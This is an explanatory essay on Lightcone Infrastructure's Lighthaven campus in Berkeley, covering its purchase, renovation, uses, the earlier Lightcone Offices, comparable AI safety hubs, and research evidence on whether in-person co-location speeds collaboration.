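# Lighthaven and the case for in-person alignment research communities

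## What is Lighthaven, and how did it come about?

Lighthaven is a conference and residency campus of about 30,000 square feet in a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Oliver Habryka leads, signed for the hotel in November 2022, renovated it and opened it to outside bookings in September 2023. Organisations rent it for conferences, training fellowships and retreats, and a few researchers work there long-term. Lightcone built the campus because it believed that people working on the dangers of advanced AI make faster progress when they can meet and work in the same place.

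Most of those people would describe their field as AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, or AI safety, a wider term that also covers misuse, security and policy. Much alignment research first appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Lightcone now runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers.

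Two overlapping communities surround this work, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong and a shared interest in forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. Many rationalists think that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction. Effective altruists try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good, and some have chosen to focus on reducing the risk from AI. Habryka has been involved in both communities. He ran the first two EA Global conferences, effective altruism's main gatherings, in 2015 and 2016, and then left the organisation responsible for them on bad terms.

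### From a website to a hotel

By 2017 LessWrong was nearly dead. It ran on a copy of an early version of Reddit's software, which nobody on the site's staff had helped write and which had deteriorated. Habryka's team rebuilt the site, and by 2024 most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level.

Each year the team interviewed the forum's main contributors about what was holding their work back. Around 2020, the answers shifted to problems a website couldn't fix. Habryka recalled in Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a November 2024 fundraising appeal, that contributors wanted to find collaborators and get detailed feedback on their ideas. The pandemic made the problem worse, but it also created an opportunity, because many people had left the San Francisco Bay Area during the lockdowns and were deciding again where to live.

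The team tested the idea in 2021 with the Sanity and Survival Summit, which brought about 80 people to a ranch outside the city. Habryka described it in *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. There were no talks. Anyone who wanted to hold a session had to write a memo of at least two pages, and the session began with at least ten minutes of silent reading. On the last day, Habryka asked the guests whether Lightcone should build a permanent campus. By his recollection, 75 to 80% said they would seriously consider changing their lives, including where they lived, to be part of one. He acknowledged that people who had just spent a year and a half at home were a biased sample. The team also adopted the name Lightcone Infrastructure for the summit, because "LessWrong" no longer described everything it did.

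Choosing a place took longer. The team wrote a full prospectus for a campus in the Presidio, a stretch of federal parkland in San Francisco with buildings for lease. Habryka's favourite was Treasure Island, halfway across the bay, with boats to carry people to either shore. The team chose Berkeley because most of the people they wanted to work with already lived on that side of the bay and were tied there by jobs and families.

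Lightcone first rented a floor in downtown Berkeley, the Lightcone Offices, as an experiment. Meanwhile, Habryka searched for a permanent site by checking the East Bay property by property in Google Maps. He found eight or nine candidates, most of them not on the market, and narrowed them to a religious school in the hills and the Rose Garden Inn.

The inn was in poor condition. Its average TripAdvisor rating had fallen from 3.8 to 2.3 in four years, and Habryka's summary of the reviews included rats, broken mattress springs and rain coming in through the fireplace. The layout was so odd that nobody could predict how hard a renovation would be. Lightcone therefore offered to rent the whole hotel for two months, hold events there, and start repairing the worst rooms before buying the property. The owner worried about being left with holes in his walls, but he agreed, and the trial gave the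 team a much better idea of the work required.

Lighthaven opened in 2023, the year that LessWrong's reference page, *Lighthaven*, gives for its establishment, but the purchase came earlier. Habryka told The Bayesian Conspiracy that he signed the final purchase agreement on 8 November, two days after FTX collapsed, which puts the signing in 2022. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major funder of effective altruist and AI safety projects. Habryka therefore had a weekend to watch that money vanish and decide whether to pull out. He went ahead, partly because a venue can charge the people who benefit from it, whereas a free forum has to rely on donations.

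Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million, with a mortgage, and spent roughly $6 million on the renovation. Its staff have rounded the total to about $20 million. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the bankruptcy estate of the crypto exchange FTX alleged in court filings that FTX had lent $1 million for the deposit and was never repaid, while Habryka denied that FTX funds had paid for any of the purchase.

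The Lightcone web developers who had rebuilt LessWrong also managed the renovation, supervising a construction crew of 15 to 20 people for about a year. Habryka hires for general ability over experience in a particular job, and he regards the renovation as the best evidence that the policy works. Lightcone's core staff was still only about eight people at the end of 2024.

### The campus

When the campus opened on 30 September 2023, it had seven buildings, 45 bedrooms that could sleep up to 80 people, and more than 20 spaces for sessions. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offered it for team retreats of 15 to 80 people and conferences of 50 to 600. The buildings had names running from A to G. According to *Lighthaven*, a listing on the venue-rental site Peerspace, Lightcone was advertising five buildings by 2026, and most of the names had changed. The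 old and new descriptions are similar enough to match the old names with the new.

| Building in 2023 | What it held in 2023 | In the 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Atrium | Common space and 7 bedrooms upstairs; party and conference space downstairs | Aumann Hall, same layout |
| Bayes House | 20 bedrooms, sessions of up to 60 people, gardens for more than 200 | Bayes House, sleeping 30, sessions of up to 50 |
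| Cottage | Storage and laundry | Cantor Cottage, a house with 4 bedrooms |
| Den | 7 offices or event rooms in front, 4 secluded bedrooms behind | Darwin Den, 6 bedrooms or session rooms in front, 4 bedrooms behind |
| Extension | 4 small rooms for sessions or sleeping, a gym, a session room for 60 | Eigenspace |
| Farmhouse | Common space with gardens and an outdoor bar | Absent |
| Guesthouse | 10 bedrooms, a block away | Absent |

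A rental listing omits the last two, but Lightcone may not have given them up. The Cottage, once used for storage, is now sleeping quarters, and the offices at the front of the Den now double as bedrooms.

Much of the campus consists of gardens, porches and small sitting areas, which Lightcone laid out to encourage small-group conversations. Large audiences are harder to accommodate. One early visitor commented on the opening announcement that Manifest, a forecasting conference, had been right at the capacity of the biggest indoor room, and that the organisers had set up a video feed outside.

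Lightcone sets its prices case by case. In 2023 its guide prices were $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. At those rates, a three-day conference for 300 people would cost $90,000 to $225,000 before catering. Groups whose work Lightcone considers good for the world can get large discounts, and some pay nothing. Customers whose only alternatives are expensive may pay more than the listed price. Tagvenue's *Eigenspace at Lighthaven*, another rental listing, gave the same range for retreats and conferences in 2026, but the guide price for shorter events had risen to $50 to $125 per person.

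### Who uses it, and for how long

Habryka's plan for Lighthaven includes four groups: people who come for a weekend, fellows on programmes lasting several weeks, visitors who stay for months, and researchers or whole organisations that stay for years. Some members of each group are meant to move on to the next. He compares the visitors to a river and the people who remain to the shore built up by its sediment. As of late 2024, Lightcone had concentrated on the first two groups.

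Lighthaven is most visibly used for weekend conferences. LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that Lightcone itself organises, began in 2024 and drew more than 600 people in 2025, including Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Manifest is about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. ILIAD is a conference on theoretical AI alignment, and The Curve brings AI researchers together with people from policy and other fields to debate where AI is going. Effective altruists have held a regional conference, EAGxBerkeley, on the campus.

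In its December fundraiser, Lightcone Infrastructure called 2025 Lighthaven's busiest year. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, booked the venue for a total of five months. In November, Lightcone ran the first Inkhaven, a residency in which 41 writers each committed to publishing a blog post every day for a month. The only other event Lightcone organised itself that year was LessOnline. Outside groups ran nearly everything else, with Lightcone providing the rooms and some practical help.

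Lighthaven had few long-term residents. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure named six people it supported on the campus: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. Wentworth is an independent alignment researcher who often works with Lorell. Smith is best known on LessWrong for writing about human genetic engineering, so the group was not wholly devoted to AI. Habryka hoped the campus would eventually house an "FHI of the West", named after the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on large-scale risks that closed in 2024. He had considered founding it all at once, but decided to let it grow slowly.

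AI safety makes up a much larger share of Lighthaven's calendar when measured by days than by number of events. MATS alone accounts for about two-fifths of the days in 2025, and the AI conferences add to that. LessWrong's list of forum posts about the campus includes announcements for six events: LessOnline, Manifest, EAGxBerkeley, ILIAD, Inkhaven and DunCon, a gathering organised by the rationalist writer Duncan Sabien. Only ILIAD is specifically about alignment, although AI is a regular subject at several of the others. The six are a small sample and lean towards events that interest LessWrong readers. Lighthaven has also hosted meetings on progress studies (research into what drives scientific and economic advance), longevity, and mathematics, including a workshop by the Topos Institute.

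Lightcone planned for this mixture from the start. In 2023, a commenter asked whether a local programming club or a Google team could book the campus, and someone in the same thread explained that Lightcone had bought it for events connected to its mission and marketed it more widely to help pay for them. A busy calendar is therefore weak evidence of how much alignment research happens there, since a booking may be for a longevity conference or a wedding.

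### Lighthaven in 2026

The mix of bookings was due to change in 2026, because MATS, the biggest AI safety programme on the calendar, was moving to its own premises. Lightcone expected to need more than a year to completely fill the large block of time this would free. It lists the campus on Peerspace for weddings as well as retreats and conferences, with room for up to 600 people.

Lightcone's small staff also took on a large project away from the campus. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Lightcone Commons* introduced a platform where wealthy donors can compare funding applications, follow the advice of evaluators they trust, and split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. Habryka expected that round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million and hoped to repeat it every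 three months. The notice for his 2026 interview with Wolf Tivy, *Oliver Habryka interview: Good Discourse Needs Leadership*, put the project at $35 million a quarter. At that rate, one quarter's grants would exceed the total Lightcone spent on buying and renovating Lighthaven.

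## Why would being in the same place speed alignment research?

The case for Lighthaven starts from Lightcone's interviews with LessWrong's contributors, who wanted collaborators and feedback more than new website features. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (October 2021), Habryka concluded that keeping the website healthy "no longer seems sufficient" for improving the long-term future. He invited anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people to get in touch.

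A reader asked Habryka whether he had ever thought a website was enough, and he replied that he had expected the online side to achieve much more on its own. He then named three abilities he thought people would need for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do, to go well. The first was doing excellent research and being good at finding out what is true. The second was coping with crises and sudden change, since he expected about ten more years at least as crazy as 2020 before AGI. The third was negotiating when the stakes were high, because somebody who finds part of a solution to alignment still has to get it adopted.

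The interviews are evidence only about research. Habryka offered no similar evidence that meeting in person helps people handle a crisis or a negotiation, and said it would take him a while to write up his more concrete reasons. Even for research, the interviews show what contributors felt they lacked, but not whether a shared building would provide it.

### What people gain by meeting

The simplest gain is faster feedback. A researcher who wants comments on a forum has to write an idea up first, and may spend days on something a colleague could have disproved in a few minutes. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, the founding document of a shared office in London, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues give the example of a ten-minute chat with someone who will look for flaws in a new idea about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. They believe that researchers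 working alone are less productive, partly because nobody challenges their ideas.

One Lightcone donor described having the beginning of an idea in a corner of Lighthaven's campus, gathering friends in a larger room to develop it, writing it up as a first LessWrong post, and later giving talks on it at three conferences. But by then the donor was exhausted and behind on other work, and declined to thank Lighthaven for any gain in productivity.

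Chance meetings matter because people often don't know whose help they need. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses AI safety organisations and visiting researchers, serves lunch and dinner partly for this reason. It says that someone describes a project over lunch, somebody else offers an idea or help, and the two are soon working together. A stranger's comment on a forum post can have the same effect, but only after the author has published it.

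Working near people also shows how they handle disagreement and whether they keep their promises, which is useful to know before starting an organisation with them or relying on them in a negotiation. However, a close community can trust the wrong person. Habryka told The Bayesian Conspiracy that FTX had a reputation as the responsible crypto exchange partly because effective altruists vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried. Around half the relevant staff of Bankman-Fried's earlier company, Alameda Research, had already quit, largely over doubts about his character. Their doubts spread less widely than the endorsements. Habryka had his own concerns about the leadership of effective altruism, but for years he did not publish them because people told him that doing so would cause a public drama.

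Learning to contribute at all is the slowest process. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment from public material, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 the best LessWrong posts had cut this to 20 to 30 hours. Habryka nevertheless thinks that three to four years usually pass between someone's first reading of LessWrong and active contribution, with a lot of in-person contact and talking to friends along the way. This is his impression, and the contact may not be what leads people to contribute, because those who find the ideas most absorbing may be the most likely both to contribute and to seek out company.

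### Designing for small conversations

Habryka took one of Lighthaven's main design principles from the ranch where Lightcone held its 2021 summit. He calls it "privacy with mutual visibility". People at a conference want to talk without interruption, but they also want to find particular people, and most venues make them choose. The ranch had five buildings around a large field. Guests sat on the porches or on couches in the middle, far enough apart to talk privately but still in view.

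The distance also made it easier to join a conversation politely. Someone walking towards two people had 15 or 20 seconds to see whether they turned and waved or kept talking to each other. Habryka estimates that he left the pair alone about 60% of the time. For guests who found such signals hard to read, the organisers acted out possible answers to "can I join?" on the first day. One answer was that they could, but should just listen for the first 20 minutes. The organisers also tried to keep sessions below nine or ten people, because they thought most people in a large group don't take part.

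Lightcone applied the same thinking to Lighthaven's many nooks, indoors and out. It designed the campus for conversations of two to six people, and a typical nook is comfortable for about eight at most, so a growing group tends to split. At an ordinary venue, people end up standing in a hallway, where a circle can grow to 20 or more. Habryka's main influence was the architect Christopher Alexander, who wrote the handbook *A Pattern Language* (1977) with five colleagues in Berkeley. An article about the book, also titled *A Pattern Language* (Shafaieh and Janik, 2019), describes a revival of interest in it as a guide to fitting physical spaces to a set of ideas.

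Owning the buildings makes it easier to experiment with the space. Lightcone has covered whole walls with whiteboards, and can turn an office for four into a bedroom for four within days. Its previous landlord wouldn't allow a completely dark room for naps because of fire regulations.

Habryka plans to use short visits to select people for long stays. Lightcone intends to pick the best of the people who attend events and fellowships and gradually invite them to become regulars or residents, so it can see how someone thinks before committing to them. Lightcone tried something closer to the reverse at its first shared office, which it closed after about a year and a half.

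### The Lightcone Offices

The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021 in space rented from the co-working company WeWork. Getting them running took three weeks. Around 500 to 600 people used them at some point, including guests and party attendees, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. Three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main office there, and participants in the MATS research fellowship came for two and a half months at a time.

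Lightcone published the costs in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), a collection of messages from Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace to the office's members. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000, which comes to $1.32 million a year. Lightcone's own staff time added roughly $75,000 a year, for a total of about $1.4 million, or at most $14,000 per person with permanent access. Habryka and Pace thought the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be because they had kept their leases short. A cheaper lease would have saved around $280,000 a year.

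Lightcone had planned to move the office into the Rose Garden Inn, but in January 2023 Pace announced that the office would close in March. Money was not the main reason. Habryka had justified the office by assuming that the surrounding community of effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers was broadly on the right track, so helping it grow would help the world. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made him doubt it much more.

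Some of the criticism concerned the office itself. Pace thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. This counts against the argument from chance meetings, since the members had shared meals and a floor for well over a year. He also found most people did little to help each other develop, with only a handful of exceptions, such as a series of mathematics talks. Pace didn't count projects, so this is a judgement, though he was well placed to make it. He had also just interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, who told him about benefits he hadn't known of and left him more hopeful about similar work in future.

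The office also created a social hierarchy. Access was free and desirable, and Lightcone decided who got it. Pace admitted that over the last year he had mostly granted access based on people's standing in the wider community, even when he knew of no great work they had done. One member told him it was often impossible to tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or were working out how to get rewarded. Habryka felt strong pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward, gave in to it, and came to think this was probably a terrible mistake. He even worried about being left out of the inner circle.

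Several alignment researchers had told Habryka that they thought better after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the core of the community. If that is common, putting researchers together could make their work worse. Habryka said he didn't know whether evidence would confirm that their thinking had improved, but that many people he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away.

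Habryka's most serious worry was that the community was making AI more capable faster than it was making it safe. He thought its ideas and members had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which were racing to build AGI. He also blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique popular among alignment researchers in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score well. He guessed that this had made AI much easier to sell and had attracted a lot of investment. On this view, a more effective shared office may do more harm, because it also makes the researchers who advance AI capabilities more productive.

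He was somewhat cautious about all this. He wrote that part of his gloom might come from seeing a community he liked become more professional and less like the one he had joined.

### What Lighthaven changed

In early 2025 a reader asked whether Lighthaven was the same idea as the closed Lightcone offices, with a bigger budget. Habryka replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which he said makes relationships less sycophantic, and that it mainly hosts programmes, with only 10 to 20 permanent people, including Lightcone's own team. He also described it as more curated and less insular, with large events that bring in neighbouring communities. Pace added that Lightcone had never concluded that in-person infrastructure was unimportant, and regretted only its choice of which community to invest in. While closing the offices, he had said he would prefer something like a continuous festival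 of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers, and Lighthaven is close to that.

Charging solves much of the problem of people coming for free resources. But Lightcone still gives large discounts to groups whose work it values, and a researcher whose fellowship pays the bill doesn't have to decide whether the place is worth the price. With few residents, Lightcone no longer has to support a hundred people it has doubts about. But the hierarchy remains, and an invitation to be one of 20 residents may well carry more prestige than a desk among a hundred.

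Short programmes should also help people who think better away from Berkeley, since they can come for the conversations and then go home. However, Lightcone hopes that the best visitors will stay, and some writers have already used a stay at Lighthaven as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area. Workshops can also help start new collaborations because they give strangers a common task, which a shared office doesn't.

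None of these changes resolves the worry about capabilities. A venue can charge full price, choose its guests well and still help people make AI more powerful. Lightcone could in principle turn away work it thinks dangerous, but outside organisations run most of the events and choose who attends. Habryka still had this concern in his 2024 appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure, where he wrote that the wider community had probably done comparable amounts of harm and good, and that he couldn't tell which was larger. He argued that Lightcone had reduced the harm.

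But this objection applies to any way of strengthening the alignment community. In 2022 Habryka had the same fear about his work on LessWrong, which brings people together online. Someone who accepts the objection has as much reason to stop funding a good forum as a good campus, and no particular reason to prefer remote research.

### Constellation and the London office

Constellation still runs the kind of daily shared office that Lightcone gave up. Its visiting fellows stay for three to six months, and it pays for their travel, housing and meals. They can't take part remotely. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, fellows are expected to be in the building at least three days a week on average, because working alongside more than 100 researchers is one of the programme's main benefits. No activities are compulsory. A fellow can stay for at most six months in any two years,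 so new people keep arriving and most fellows go home. The centre has over 300 visitors a week, according to the page for another Constellation programme, the *Astra Fellowship*.

Constellation says in an advertisement for fellows that collaborations begin over lunch, but it names no projects. The claim is plausible, though Pace had hoped to see almost exactly that at the Lightcone Offices and mostly didn't.

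LISA opened in London in September 2023. Its founders make many of the same arguments, and like Lightcone they charge long-term users, at rates that depend on what people can afford. They are more specific about what a group can do that a lone researcher can't, such as attracting well-known speakers, finding early employees, and sharing the legal work of setting up a charity. LISA's *Testimonials* gives two modest but real examples from a member organisation that teaches AI safety courses. The organisation says it found extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government, and that it was working with a civil servant who regularly used the office and could talk to researchers directly.

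Funders have backed the London office too. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a grant of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million), recommended that March. That is somewhat more than the Lightcone Offices cost in a year.

Both centres are proud that former members have taken safety jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023, Habryka saw a steady supply of talented people to those companies as part of the problem. Whether such a move counts as a success depends on whether safety researchers at a leading AI company make it more careful or mainly help it compete.

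### The case for staying dispersed

The London founders' argument for a shared office also implies that not everyone should be expected to come to Berkeley. Fox and colleagues say some people who would like to work on AI safety can't or won't move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. A commenter on Lightcone's 2021 announcement described a friend who was ready to leave a job in finance but not a city, a house and a partner with a career. The commenter argued that there were surely more qualified people outside the Bay Area than in it, yet the organisations there were all competing for the same few and complaining of a shortage.

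A member of Lightcone's team largely agreed. The team thought success within five to ten years would include a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and growing hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities. Lightcone had started in the Bay Area because the organisations already there could fill an office.

Living there is also expensive. Habryka has used $3,500 a month as a typical rent for a studio apartment, or $42,000 a year. Constellation covers rent for its visiting fellows, but with donors' money. The same money would support a researcher for much longer in a cheaper city.

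Economists have long argued that industries may grow faster when they concentrate in a few places. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* traces this idea to Alfred Marshall in the 1890s and later work by Michael Porter, though Brookings itself wants AI development to spread to more American regions. The argument also applies imperfectly to alignment research because it is about growth, while alignment researchers need to catch one another's mistakes, which is harder if they all think alike.

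*Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* warns that researchers with the same intellectual background are likely to miss the same things. If they have learned to think about AI in different ways, one of them may notice what the others have missed. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that too much geographic concentration leads to groupthink and a neglect of new ideas. It argues that debate between British and Bay Area researchers, who already have different priorities, has improved the work of both groups.

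Distance alone won't make researchers' views more varied, though. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many leading alignment researchers say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings helped persuade them to join the field, and anyone with an internet connection can read those. A researcher in Warsaw who spends every evening on LessWrong may share more assumptions with Berkeley's alignment researchers than a Berkeley economist does. Lighthaven's conferences on forecasting, progress and mathematics could therefore reduce groupthink more than scattering the same people across several cities would, provided that the outsiders who attend argue with the regulars.

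Location affects whom researchers meet by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation that Yudkowsky founded, once considered leaving Berkeley. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, which a MIRI employee wrote in a personal capacity, lists MIRI's main options as the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* complains that an earlier debate about where to put a headquarters dwelt on nature walks, ticks and food delivery, and barely covered political diversity or proximity to courts, congressional staff and financial markets. The London office does better on this point, since its founders chose a city where researchers and policymakers are within half an hour of each other.

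Few advocates of dispersal want everyone to work alone at home. *Say Nay to the Bay as the Default* expects new hubs to form as people start projects in the cities where they already want to live, and *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* recommends local offices partly because they motivate people who now work remotely. Both accept much of the argument for meeting in person but object to making people move to one expensive place to do it. A campus for short visits fits that view fairly well, but not if it gradually draws its best visitors to Berkeley permanently.

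## Does the evidence show that it works?

Several studies have tested whether meeting in person leads researchers to work together, and they mostly find that it does. In the most convincing ones, a lottery or an accident determined who met. This matters because people who choose to share a building often have other reasons to collaborate. The subjects were doctors, political scientists and laboratory researchers, so applying the results to AI alignment takes some guesswork. Lightcone has published figures about Lighthaven, but most measure how much people like the venue.

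### Meeting for an evening or a weekend

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran an experiment at the symposia, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly divided the 402 participants among 12 rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with every participant's poster and contact details, so people in different rooms could read about each other's ideas but hadn't discussed them in the session.

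Two people who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, but the chance was still tiny, rising from 0.16% to 0.28%. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so without sharing a room. With so few pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Slides on the Innovation Growth Lab's website give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, and in some versions of the analysis the effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

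The eight additional pairs took about 600 hours of researchers' time in the rooms, or 75 hours per pair. That is a small amount of time if even a few of the projects were good. But about two-thirds of the applications included only one person from the symposium, so most applicants worked with people they hadn't met there.

The experiment supports organised encounters more than chance ones. Everyone mingled over refreshments for 15 minutes between the two halves of the session, but neither attending on the same evening nor having neighbouring posters significantly affected whether two people applied together. A 15-minute break is weak evidence about what a weekend in Lighthaven's gardens can do, but the result suggests that organisers should give people a reason to explain their work to each other.

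A grant application is also only the start of a collaboration. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed the publications of 306 of the participants for six years. On average, people who had shared a room wrote no more papers together than people who hadn't. The effect may depend on how much their specialties overlap. Among pairs who talked at the symposium, those whose medical specialties partly overlapped later wrote about 1.2 more papers together, while those with the same specialty wrote about one fewer. The gain is doubtful, since fewer than 2% of all pairs had partly overlapping specialties and the confidence interval includes zero.

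If the pattern is real, alignment researchers may gain more from meeting people in neighbouring fields, such as mathematics or forecasting, than from meeting each other. However, Boudreau and colleagues found that, in the short run, joint grant applications increased most among people in the same clinical area. It may be easiest to start a project with someone who does similar work, even if others would make better long-term partners.

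The American Political Science Association's annual meeting is a much larger gathering, usually attracting about 3,000 academics. In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the organisers to cancel it with less than 48 hours' notice. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) compared the people who would have attended with those at a rival conference that went ahead. The cancellation reduced a person's chance of co-authoring an article with another would-be attendee by 16%. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the academics were expected to produce 624 joint papers but published only 548.

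Those 76 papers are not necessarily a loss to political science, because some of the academics may have written with other people instead. But Campos and colleagues also found that papers by people who attended the same conference were more successful, especially when the team was new or its members worked in different places. Many of Lighthaven's visitors fit that description. The better results may partly reflect who goes to conferences, since the hurricane did not randomise which teams formed at the conferences that took place.

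Conferences also help people notice existing work. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2020) used the same cancellation and a sample of 29,142 papers, and found that presenting a paper at the meeting raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. The effect could be smaller in alignment, where many researchers already read each other's work on LessWrong.

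### Is a video call good enough?

Researchers who live far apart can also talk by video, which avoids much of the delay of writing an idea up for a forum. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested how well this works with 1,490 employees of a telecommunications infrastructure company in five countries. They randomly assigned pairs of employees to meet face to face or by video, and asked each pair to think of product ideas and choose one to submit, according to Nature Asia. The pairs in the same room had more ideas and more creative ones. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Ideas on mute* put the difference at about one idea per pair, or 17%. A similar experiment with more than 600 students found a gap of 14%, according to Daily Sabah's *Pandemic-era videoconferencing impedes creativity, study says*.

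Brucks and Levav think the screen is responsible. People on a video call spent almost twice as long looking at their partner and less time looking around, which may have narrowed their thinking. But the video pairs were just as good at choosing between ideas, and Scientific American reports that the ideas they finally submitted were no different in quality.

The experiment supports only part of the case for Lighthaven. Coming up with a new research direction resembles the first task, in which people in the same room did better, while looking for the flaw in a colleague's argument is closer to the second, in which they didn't. If the comparison holds, a researcher who mainly needs criticism could get much of it over video, as long as they already know whom to call. Brucks and Levav chose the pairs, so their experiment could not test how people find each other.

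### Sharing a building for years

The best evidence on permanent offices comes from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, where the discovery that asbestos was dangerous forced laboratories to move repeatedly between 1997 and 2014. The labs often moved at short notice and had little say over where they went, so many got neighbours they hadn't chosen. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, combined the labs' locations with 39,527 of their publications. In the data, the moves brought 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

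Sharing a building made two labs 3.5 times as likely to work together. As at Harvard, collaboration was rare, with only 0.4% of all pairs working together in a given year. For a pair starting at that rate, sharing a building would raise the chance to about 1.4%. The effect was strongest for labs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, such as those working on very different subjects.

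Separating two labs had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. This suggests that researchers who already know each other can keep working together from a distance, which is encouraging for a campus that people visit and then leave. But the labs had often been neighbours for years, and a friendship formed over a weekend may not last as well.

Distance did affect the quality of the work. Collaborating labs that shared a building were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, but they also seem to have published more weak papers. Separation had the opposite effects. Catalini attributes both results to the ease of working together nearby, which lets labs put more effort into a good idea but also lets them pursue a mediocre one. A short stay, which is mostly what Lighthaven offers, may therefore be enough to find a collaborator, but a difficult project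 goes better when the collaborators share a building.

The Paris results are also relevant to the worry that alignment researchers in Berkeley think too much alike. Labs that came to share a building grew more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, even in work they did separately, while labs that moved apart became less similar. Some of this convergence is just people learning from each other.

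Overall, labs also did more of their research internally and less with other labs on campus while the relocations were going on. Their new neighbours may have been a poor match, since nobody had placed them together for the sake of their research. Well-chosen neighbours might collaborate more, but the effect of placing them together would be harder to measure, because they might have collaborated anyway.

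The Harvard symposia and the political science conference both date from 2012, and Catalini's publication data end in 2010. Video calls have since become common at work, so the advantage of meeting in person may now be smaller.

### What visitors and researchers report

Guests rate Lighthaven highly. By late 2024, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, they had given the venue an average of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10, at conferences whose organisers had agreed to ask them for a rating. The organisers of every annual conference wanted to return the following year. At LessOnline in 2025, the festival's biggest year, 360 of the more than 600 guests filled in a feedback form, rating the venue 9.1 and the event 8.5.

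These are excellent scores for a conference venue, but they measure satisfaction. A researcher could give the campus full marks and go home without a new idea or collaborator. The guests were also comparing Lighthaven with other venues, so a donor couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether they would have made as much progress at home.

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, which used to fund Lightcone, surveyed people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, including AI. It asked what had helped them start that work or do it better. About 200 people responded in 2020 and 350 in 2023. In the 2023 survey, respondents picked the four most important influences from a long list, and about 15 chose something Lightcone had done other than LessWrong. Lighthaven had not yet opened, so they must have had earlier projects in mind, such as the Lightcone Offices.

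The 2023 survey is more informative about gatherings in general. About 70 respondents chose effective altruism conferences and 90 chose university groups, compared with 40 for LessWrong and 45 for Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. But the most popular choice, with 125 mentions, was 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that mainly publishes online. Lightcone Infrastructure divided each project's mentions by its budget and got 3.6 mentions per million dollars for the conferences, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 6.8 for its own work, including LessWrong. Habryka called this "an abuse of numbers". It is also weak evidence about Lighthaven, because most of Lightcone's mentions came from the website.

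In 2020, Open Philanthropy estimated the cost per unit of impact, giving more weight to the people whose work it valued most. SPARC, a summer programme for talented teenagers, was the cheapest of five projects at $9. LessWrong came next at $46, and the Center for Applied Rationality, best known for its in-person workshops, was the most expensive at $273. SPARC's figure understates its cost because it excludes the value of its volunteers' time. Even so, the in-person programmes differed far more than one would expect from a general argument for meeting in person.

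Eli Rose, a grantmaker who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thinks the surveys are good evidence that LessWrong has affected people's careers. But Rose pointed out that the respondents were mostly people who had benefited from something in the field, and doubted that the surveys captured harm well. Somebody who found Berkeley's alignment community off-putting and went into another field would never have received a survey invitation. Rose had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects, including Lighthaven.

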